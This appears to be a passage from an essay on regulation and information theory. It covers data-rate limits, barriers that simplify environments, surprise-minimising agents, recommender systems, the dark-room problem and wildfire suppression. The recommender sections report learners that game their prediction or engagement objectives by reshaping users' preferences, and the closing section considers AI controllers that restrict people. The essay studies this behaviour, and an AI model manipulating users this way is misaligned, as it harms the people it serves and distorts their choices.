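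Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies in an interval one centimetre wide, and each step stretches that interval to *a* centimetres. If the controller can receive one of *M* messages, the best it can do is divide the stretched interval into *M* equal parts, learn which part holds the error and shift that part back to the centre. The new interval is *a*/*M* centimetres wide, which is narrower than the original only if *M* is greater than *a*.

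A system that doubles its errors each step needs more than 1 bit per step. Cutting the growth factor a to 1.1 reduces the need to about 0.14 bits per step. One yes-or-no message every seven steps is then enough, because errors grow by a factor of 1.95 over seven steps, which is less than 2. Someone who cannot afford a faster sensor can slow the growth of errors instead.

If a is less than 1, errors die away by themselves and the controller needs no information to keep them bounded. This is true of a hanging broom, the marble in Ashby's bowl, and most things that people call stable.

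Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives the same rule. Stretching an interval by a factor of a adds log₂ a bits to the entropy of the error each step, so O is negative, and a regulator must take in at least that many bits each step to keep the entropy from rising. They checked this by simulating the logistic map, a chaotic system in which small differences grow on average at each step. Around the four target points they chose, the growth was between 0.25 and 0.79 bits a step. In about 10,000 simulated runs, the spread of the controlled system never fell below the theoretical minimum. It came close to the minimum when the sensor rounded its readings, and stayed well above it when the sensor added random noise.

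Few controllers can use messages of varying length, and those that can't may need more than an average of log₂ a bits. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if the controller receives one of a fixed number of messages at each step, the smallest sufficient number is the whole part of a, plus one. For 1 ≤ a < 2, the range in which they place many realistic systems, that is two messages, or 1 bit.

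Their controller learns only which side of the target the error is on, and then corrects by half the largest error it has to allow for. If no disturbance is larger than B, it can keep the error within B/(1 − a/2). This limit is about 2.2 B when a is 1.1 but 20 B when a is 1.9, so one bit per step gives much looser control of the faster system.

In these results, "stabilise" means only that a certain average of the error stays bounded. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* covers controllers that rely on a noisy line over which no message is ever completely certain to arrive correctly. For these controllers, the chance that the error exceeds a given size falls, at best, as a power of that size, much more slowly than for a bell curve. A controller that meets the data-rate condition will therefore still have large errors, though rarely.

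Changing the dynamics can require a large physical change. An upright broom falls at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of its length, so reducing a from 2 to 1.1 with the same interval between corrections would take a broom about 53 times as long. Changing the dynamics also requires knowledge of the system. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, note that the minimum rate for a system known exactly depends only on the product of the factors by which its unstable parts grow. Two parts that grow by 2 and 1.5 per step, for example, need log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. When the engineer knows those parts only roughly and some messages get lost, the conditions Okano and Ishii derive also depend on the size of the uncertainty and the rate of loss.

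### What the controller knows after the wall goes up

Suppose the surroundings are each day in one of eight equally likely states, so their entropy is 3 bits, and each state needs a different response. Somebody then builds a wall that leaves only state 1 possible. The simplest optimal regulator now gives the same response every day, which satisfies the 1970 theorem in the way that critics of its proof found trivial.

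Now suppose the wall fails at random on 1 per cent of days, and on those days any of the eight states may occur with equal probability. A regulator with one fixed response lets each state through as a separate outcome. State 1 occurs on 99.125 per cent of days and each of the other seven on 0.125 per cent, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.10 bits. On days when the wall fails, it is 3 bits. The lower figure describes a long record of days and would be a poor guide to what to do during a failure.

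The 1970 theorem gives no reason to keep responses for states 2 to 8 if the wall never fails, because those states then have a probability of zero. If the wall can fail, however rarely, and the regulator can see the state, the best regulator again has eight responses, because it reduces the entropy from 0.10 bits to zero. But a designer who valued sensors and spare responses by the average number of bits they removed would find them hardly worth having. Whether to keep them depends on the harm done on the three or four days a year when the wall fails, which entropy does not measure.

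As a precaution, the regulator can check the wall, which takes little information. One yes-or-no report a day on whether it has held carries about 0.08 bits on average, and a regulator that gets a bad report can start looking at the state itself. Kostina and colleagues built a similar check into their controller to cope with the occasional disturbance larger than B. After every few corrections, the controller uses one bit to find out whether the error has escaped the range it assumes. If so, it stops correcting and searches ever wider ranges until it finds the error, then returns to normal. This works only because the controller can still make the large correction needed afterwards. A regulator behind the wall that had got rid of seven of its responses would have no useful response to a bad report.

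The wall also stops the regulator from learning. Over 800 days, it would see each state about 100 times without the wall, but with the wall it would see each of the other seven only about once, when the wall failed. If state 5 had become much more common, or a ninth state had appeared, those few failures would be very unlikely to reveal it. The regulator's knowledge of what lies behind the wall dates from before the wall was built and grows less reliable with time. Sensors on the far side would correct this, but they would bring back part of the cost that the wall was meant to save.

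### Choosing and placing the barrier

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem leaves out the knowledge needed to pick the right action. O is the result of the best response, and the theorem assumes that the regulator has already found that response. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged in 2000 that an open-loop controller often has no reasonable way to tell which actions are best, or even possible, without information about the system's state.

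Suppose the lamp has four unlabelled buttons, of which one is the master switch and the other three only toggle the lamp. A person who presses a button at random each evening lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.95. A person who knows which button is the master switch removes the whole bit. That knowledge amounts to 2 bits and has to be acquired only once, so after two evenings the person has removed as much entropy as the information they acquired.

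The two sides of the dispute about shrinking the environment are therefore talking about different information. Supporters are right that nobody needs to know whether the lamp is on tonight, but opponents are right that somebody had to know which button to press, or else try the buttons and look at the lamp. This knowledge may be tiny compared with what it saves, as it was for Ashby's thermostat, but the theorem implies no general minimum for it. The lamp is also an easy case, because a wrong button does no harm. A wrong barrier in a market or a river may be expensive to build, and its effect may take a long time to appear.

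The choice also depends on which disturbances occur. In the table with four states, A removes a full bit from a system that is always in state 1 or 2, but nothing from one that is always in state 3 or 4. A designer who misjudges how often each state occurs may install a barrier that merges states that never arise. The theorem limits how much a barrier can achieve but doesn't guarantee a minimum.

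This matters most when the disturbances come from people. The ceiling holds for any starting distribution, so it still applies if an opponent studies the barrier before choosing a state. But the barrier may then remove no entropy, because the opponent will pick states 3 and 4 once A is in place. The designer would have to know what the opponent could do, as well as what they had done so far.

It is also uncertain who has this knowledge. The person who builds a barrier may know the disturbances well from living with them, but a successor sees only a quiet system and cannot tell from it whether the barrier still does anything. A controller that restricts its surroundings because it cannot predict them starts with even less knowledge. It might still succeed if the restriction were broad enough to merge every state that mattered, because it would then not need to know which state will occur.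 Only the record of actual attempts can indicate how broad the restriction would have to be in a forest, a market or a country.

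## Evidence from systems made more predictable by intervention

Machine learning offers the most controlled attempts to simplify an environment, because a programmer can reward a program for making its world predictable and then measure the result. In reinforcement learning, the program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The basic experiments, from 2019 to 2022, used small agents in simulated worlds. This makes the measurements exact, but the worlds contain only what their designers put into them.

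### Agents that learn to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents no goal except to avoid surprise. During each episode (one game or trial), the agent keeps a statistical summary of the states it has met. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of the probability that the summary assigns to that state, so familiar states earn more. Maximizing this reward minimizes the entropy of the agent's states, which is also the standard of success in the Good Regulator Theorem. But the theorem assumes that the regulator cannot change how often each state occurs, and these agents can.

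They illustrate the idea with a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. A simplified version shows how the reward works. There are four equally likely kinds of weather outside, the inside of the shelter is always the same, and the robot has met each kind of weather once. It estimates probabilities by counting, adding one to each of the five states' counts so that none has a probability of zero. Each kind of weather then has a probability of 2/9 and the shelter 1/9. The first step inside brings 3.17 bits of surprise, against 2.17 for staying out, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would stay outside. The second step inside brings 2.32 bits, the third 1.87 and the tenth 0.85, while staying outside always brings at least 2 bits on average.

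The experiments used games and simulated robots in environments that change whether or not the agent acts. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost games, although it had no reward for clearing rows and no penalty for losing. In two games taken from *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated human figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal despite random forces and objects thrown at it.

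Berseth and colleagues measured the drop in entropy by comparing each agent with one that acted at random. They also tested an agent with the opposite reward, which favored novelty. The state representation differs between games, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Game | Surprise-avoiding agent | Novelty-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (*Doom*) | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
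| Take Cover (*Doom*) | −7.3 | −1.2 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |
| River Raid | +5.8 | −5.5 |

Entropy fell substantially in games where disturbances arise on their own. In River Raid, however, the agent rewarded for avoiding surprise had higher entropy than one acting at random, so rewarding predictability does not ensure it. Berseth and colleagues expected poor results on most Atari games, where the agent's surroundings do not become disordered on their own.

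The case closest to building a barrier is a maze in which enemies chase the agent. The maze contains a safe room that the enemies cannot enter, but the doors leading to it move between episodes. An agent trained only to avoid surprise did not explore enough to reach the room. When it was also rewarded during training for visiting unfamiliar states, it learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early in the episode and lowered it for the rest. Like the lid on the water bath, the safe room works without any information about where the enemies are, but the agent had to find out how to get there.

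Berseth and colleagues say that which kinds of observation a surprise-avoiding agent receives strongly influences what it does. An agent that could not see the fireballs would get no reward for dodging them, unless the damage showed up in some other way. The agents' summaries also restart with each episode, so the experiments do not test whether an agent would keep its surroundings simple over a long life, which Berseth and colleagues call a challenge for future work.

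A reward for predictability can also be added to an ordinary goal. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this in a simulated energy-control task, where a weight of about 0.12 on the added reward worked best. With that weight, energy use was steadier throughout training than with the ordinary reward alone, and the trained agent produced a steadier environment.

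### Recommenders that change their users

A system can make people more predictable without being asked to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose only task was to predict well. Like Russell's click-seeking algorithm, such a learner can gain by changing people so that they become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such a change "auto-induced distributional shift", since the learner's own behaviour alters the distribution of its inputs. They also distinguish having an incentive from acting on it, because some training methods do not reveal the gain to the learner.

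Two small tests examined which training methods lead a learner to make its data easier to predict. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best honest predictions are 0 and 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero next time. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error and removes all the error in the first number a step later. If the first number has a variance of 1, this lowers the learner's average squared error by about 0.75 per step. Plain training, which corrects each prediction by its immediate error, almost never produced this behavior.

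Population-based training often produced this failure. It trains many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 soon has a lower error than its rivals, so its copies spread. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements. The learners had the same goal as before, and none was instructed to look ahead.

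The other test is a game that an agent plays against its own past choices. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point at the next step, so an agent trained to count only the present reward should always defect. Plain training again passed. But Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any population, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeats its previous move, so the algorithm credited its current cooperation with a reward that earlier cooperation had produced.

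This weakens the case for training recommenders only on the next click, a natural way to stop them from shaping people's tastes. Krueger and colleagues tried another remedy, context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. Any later benefit from one learner's changes to its surroundings then goes to a different learner. The method brought failures close to the level of plain training in both tests, but it did not work well in a larger simulation of a news service.

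In that simulation, showing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article use the service less. After a few hundred steps, the readers were typically all of one type. If there had been eight equally common types at the start, the entropy of the reader's type would have fallen from 3 bits to zero. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed the interests more. The accuracy measure does not reflect the loss of readers who left.

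Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation, so the simulation is not evidence that real news services shift their readers. It does show that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the goal stays the same. This effect appeared only in learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Below that, population-based training changed readers less than plain training did.

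Carroll and colleagues simulated users who stay but whose preferences change. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. They made users' choices less random in some parts of the circle, and least random near 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences moved there. Each recommender could choose among only six mixes of items at each step.

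In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to one spot on the circle. One trained for immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree. When items were chosen at random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite side. Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose in three ways and averaged the scores over 1,000 simulated users.

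| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Users' initial preferences | Preferences they would have had with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the immediate one, but from items that users would have found worthless by their initial tastes. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30 per cent and kept preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

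The recommender, which had six possible responses, thus gained by reducing the variety of its users, as supporters of shrinking the environment would expect. It learned to do this by trial and error, without an explicit model of how preferences change. Avoiding this simplification took more modelling, because the penalty requires an estimate of what users would have preferred if the recommender had left them alone. A penalised recommender trained on a learned model of the users did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves, with a total score of 15.52 against 16.05.

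Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice. They also ran several recommenders from the same starting point and never switched one off, so their comparisons don't show whether the users' earlier variety would return.

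### The dark room

An older dispute in brain science concerns the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their surprise low. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, and an organism can reduce it when it cannot calculate surprise itself. Critics object that an animal following the principle would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, yet animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

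Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. In a dark room the sensory input never changes, so its entropy, H(s), is zero. The quantity that matters is H(s|m), the average surprise of the sensations under the agent's model m. (Because m is one fixed model, this is not a conditional entropy of the kind in Ashby's proof.) If an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/8 at any moment, each moment in the room brings 3 bits of surprise. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99 per cent, each moment brings about 0.01 bits. Friston writes that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and he takes the animals that do live in caves as confirmation.

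Friston also cites the 1970 theorem to support the claim that an agent becomes a model of its environment. The theorem supports a much weaker claim. Its model is a mapping from states to responses, while Friston's assigns probabilities to sensations and includes the animal's body as well as its brain.

Thornton objects that the reply explains too much. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, all built to reduce surprise, that see a pink blob in the corner of the picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another finds blobs normal and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Each behaves consistently with its own way of assigning probabilities, so the principle fits any of them. Clark answers that selection would remove robots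 with unsuitable expectations, which is reasonable, but then selection explains much of the behaviour.

The reply also needs expectations about sequences, not just single moments. Suppose an animal expects to spend 40 per cent of its hours feeding, 30 per cent moving and 30 per cent resting, whatever it did the hour before. Living in those proportions brings an average of 1.57 bits of surprise an hour. Feeding all the time brings only 1.32, because the animal then spends every hour on the activity it most expects. If its model instead gives only a 10 per cent chance that one hour of feeding follows another, constant feeding brings 3.32 bits an hour. Friston does say that the models must embody "itinerant wandering" through sensory states, and the reply depends heavily on this condition.

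The original objection concerns an agent that looks for a dark room. An agent that can empty the room it is already in poses a different problem, which the 2012 paper touches on only when Clark remarks that people grow up in "designer environments" left by earlier generations. If the agent's expectations are fixed, Friston's reply still limits how much it gains by emptying the room. Suppose the surroundings take sixteen equally likely states, and the agent's model gives 24 per cent to each of four of them and divides the remaining 4 per cent equally among the other twelve. Average surprise is 6.7 bits. If the agent shuts out the twelve, surprise falls to 2.1 bits. Removing any of the last four brings no further reduction, so the agent may leave them.

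Berseth and colleagues point out that humans, too, shield themselves from surprise by building cities with homes, water and power. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, which studies agents and the surroundings they alter, gives the usual explanation for why humans don't stay in dark rooms: such rooms are predictable, but humans don't expect to spend long periods in them. This implies that an agent will change its surroundings to better match its expectations, which might mean furnishing a room or emptying it. These changes protect others who live there only to the extent that the agent's expectations match their needs.

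The limit disappears if expectations follow experience. The surprise-avoiding robot did not expect a shelter at first, but after ten steps inside one, it would have found few things less surprising. An agent that empties its room and then learns to expect an empty room ends up in a dark, empty room with very little surprise. Friston would have to appeal to survival here, since an animal that removed its food along with its surprises would die. That answer works for animals, but a program does not have to find electricity and repairs in the room if people supply them.

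Sun and Firestone (2020) later doubted that exploration pays off often enough to explain why people leave dark rooms, pointing to dancing, riding rollercoasters, giving to charity and reading poetry. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent reducing its errors over the long run has to seek information now, even if its errors rise for a while, and that its expected future free energy includes a term that rewards learning. They conceded that the theory might not explain rollercoasters in detail.

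This explains very well why the agent searches for the safe room and accepts surprise on the way, but it gives the agent less reason to keep exploring afterwards. Seth and colleagues note that an agent may be able to remove a source of uncertainty by changing its environment, instead of learning about that source. Which is easier depends on the agent's powers, and once the source is gone, the agent has nothing left there to be curious about. The dark-room replies therefore answer the critics' question well, but they give little assurance about an agent that can alter its surroundings and revise its expectations to match.

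### Managed nature and wildfire

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, argue that attempts to make nature more predictable tend to go wrong in the same way. Managers reduce the natural variation of a resource, often with some success at first, but the system then becomes less resilient, meaning less able to absorb outside shocks. Holling and Meffe argue that more control does not fix this. Their "Golden Rule" is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

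According to Holling and Meffe, command and control assumes that a problem is well bounded, clearly defined, relatively simple and generally linear, with effects proportional to causes. The managers they describe therefore had poor models of what they managed, and it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from those models and how much from the lost variation. Following the Golden Rule would also require a better model, because managers would have to know which types of variation are critical. *The Pathology of Command and Control* adds that even the theory's founding works state it informally and somewhat inconsistently, which makes it difficult to test.

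Putting out a wildfire leaves fuel for the next one, as foresters have long known. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, studied another effect, which they call the suppression bias. Crews can easily put out mild fires but can rarely stop extreme ones, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme.

Researchers simulated thousands of fires with identical weather, fuel and starting days, and varied only how crews responded. Under maximum suppression, crews reached each fire within an hour. Under a "progressive" policy, they let mild fires burn and fought intense ones harder. A third set burned with no suppression. Each simulation covered a range of dryness or fuel equal to 240 years of expected change, and 40 repetitions produced 5 million fires for each range.

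| Result | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average severity, on a scale from 0 to 3 | – | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Maximum suppression increased fire severity as much as 102 years of drying did for fires that nobody fights. It also made fires more alike in their ecological effects. The total burned area was smaller than without suppression, which is what most people ask of the policy, but it grew faster from that low base as conditions worsened.

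The simulation shows a weakness of entropy as a standard of regulation. Under maximum suppression, 97 to 99 per cent of fires stayed below 121 hectares in all but the most extreme conditions. If the figure is 98 per cent, an observer who records only whether each fire was small or large has about 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so the forest looks well regulated. But the largest 1 per cent of fires produced 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent when nobody fought them. As with the wall that fails on 1 per cent of days, entropy is a poor guide to the harm. The real pattern in the United States is similar, with 1 per cent of fires accounting for 98 per cent of the burned area.

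Kreider and colleagues also suggest that when crews put out the mild fires, most people see only the destructive ones and are then less likely to support letting any fire burn.

The model's simplifications could make the estimated effect too small or too large. Each simulated fire starts on land that earlier fires have not touched, so the fuel that suppression leaves behind has no effect, and Kreider and colleagues think the true effect may be larger for that reason. Fuel in the model is also uniform and continuous, and a fire that nobody fights burns for as long as the weather allows. Nearly all such fires can therefore grow large, which may help explain why the largest 1 per cent account for such a small share of the area burned without suppression.

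*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* simulates Mediterranean landscapes, and its results are more favourable to suppression. Strong active firefighting reduced the burned area by up to about 89 per cent, with little difference between climates, while an "opportunistic" strategy reduced it by only 9 to 11 per cent. Without suppression, large fires accounted for 82 to 85 per cent of the burned area, and strong active suppression lowered that share. Firefighting reduced the total burned area in both simulations. They differ on whether the remaining fires are worse, which seems to depend on how the crews choose their fires and how the model lays out the fuel.

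The variety that suppression removes therefore returns in one simulation as a few very severe fires, and mostly does not return in the other. Firefighting is also more like an active defense than a passive barrier, because crews have to find and attack each fire. Prescribed burning, in which managers start mild fires on purpose, changes the land and reduces the damage later fires can do. Kreider and colleagues recommend it alongside the progressive policy, which would keep much of the natural variation that Holling and Meffe wanted to preserve. They accept that crews may still have to put out every fire they can near houses.

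### How the cases bear on the two theorems

Experiments cannot refute a theorem, so these cases can only help show where the two results apply. The surprise-avoiding agents come closest to the terms of the 1970 theorem, although they can change which states occur. Berseth and colleagues measured the entropy of the states but not how much information the agents used, so their results cannot show how much of the fall in entropy came from a well-placed barrier and how much from watching and responding.

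The recommender systems fit Ashby's law if readers' types and tastes count as disturbances, but the experimenters measured accuracy and engagement instead of variety in bits, and they chose the rules for how tastes change. Holling and Meffe's argument is an analogy, because resilience has no counterpart in either theorem. The closest equivalent is a stock of responses to disturbances that have not occurred recently. The fire simulation is also an analogy, except that it directly shows low entropy hiding serious harm.

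None of the simulations includes an opponent that learns. The enemies in the maze follow fixed rules, and Carroll's users shift towards preferences that will bring them more engagement, which makes the recommender's work easier. Real readers can complain, change services or deliberately click on nonsense. Critics of shrinking the environment expect trouble from these reactions, so the simulations do not test their main argument.

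The forests have the opposite weakness as evidence, because the surroundings are real or realistic but the managers understood them poorly. A much more capable controller might know which fires to leave alone, or how much variation a fishery needs, and so avoid the failure that Holling and Meffe describe. This is a fair reason not to read their argument as a prediction about advanced AI. But a controller that restricts people because it cannot predict them is in much the same position as the managers, so this reason does not apply to it.

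None of these cases involves a controller far more capable than the people around it. The only hint about capability is that Krueger's learners began to gain from changing their readers once their accuracy passed 60 per cent. This suggests that stronger learners may find such gains more often, but one threshold in one invented news service cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

A better test would simplify the surroundings in some places and leave others alone, then lift the restriction and record what returned. This is impossible when a restriction applies everywhere, because there is nothing left to compare against. Kreider and colleagues faced a similar problem with wildfire. Almost no land remains where nobody fights fires, even in remote wilderness, so they used simulation to study the effects of suppression.
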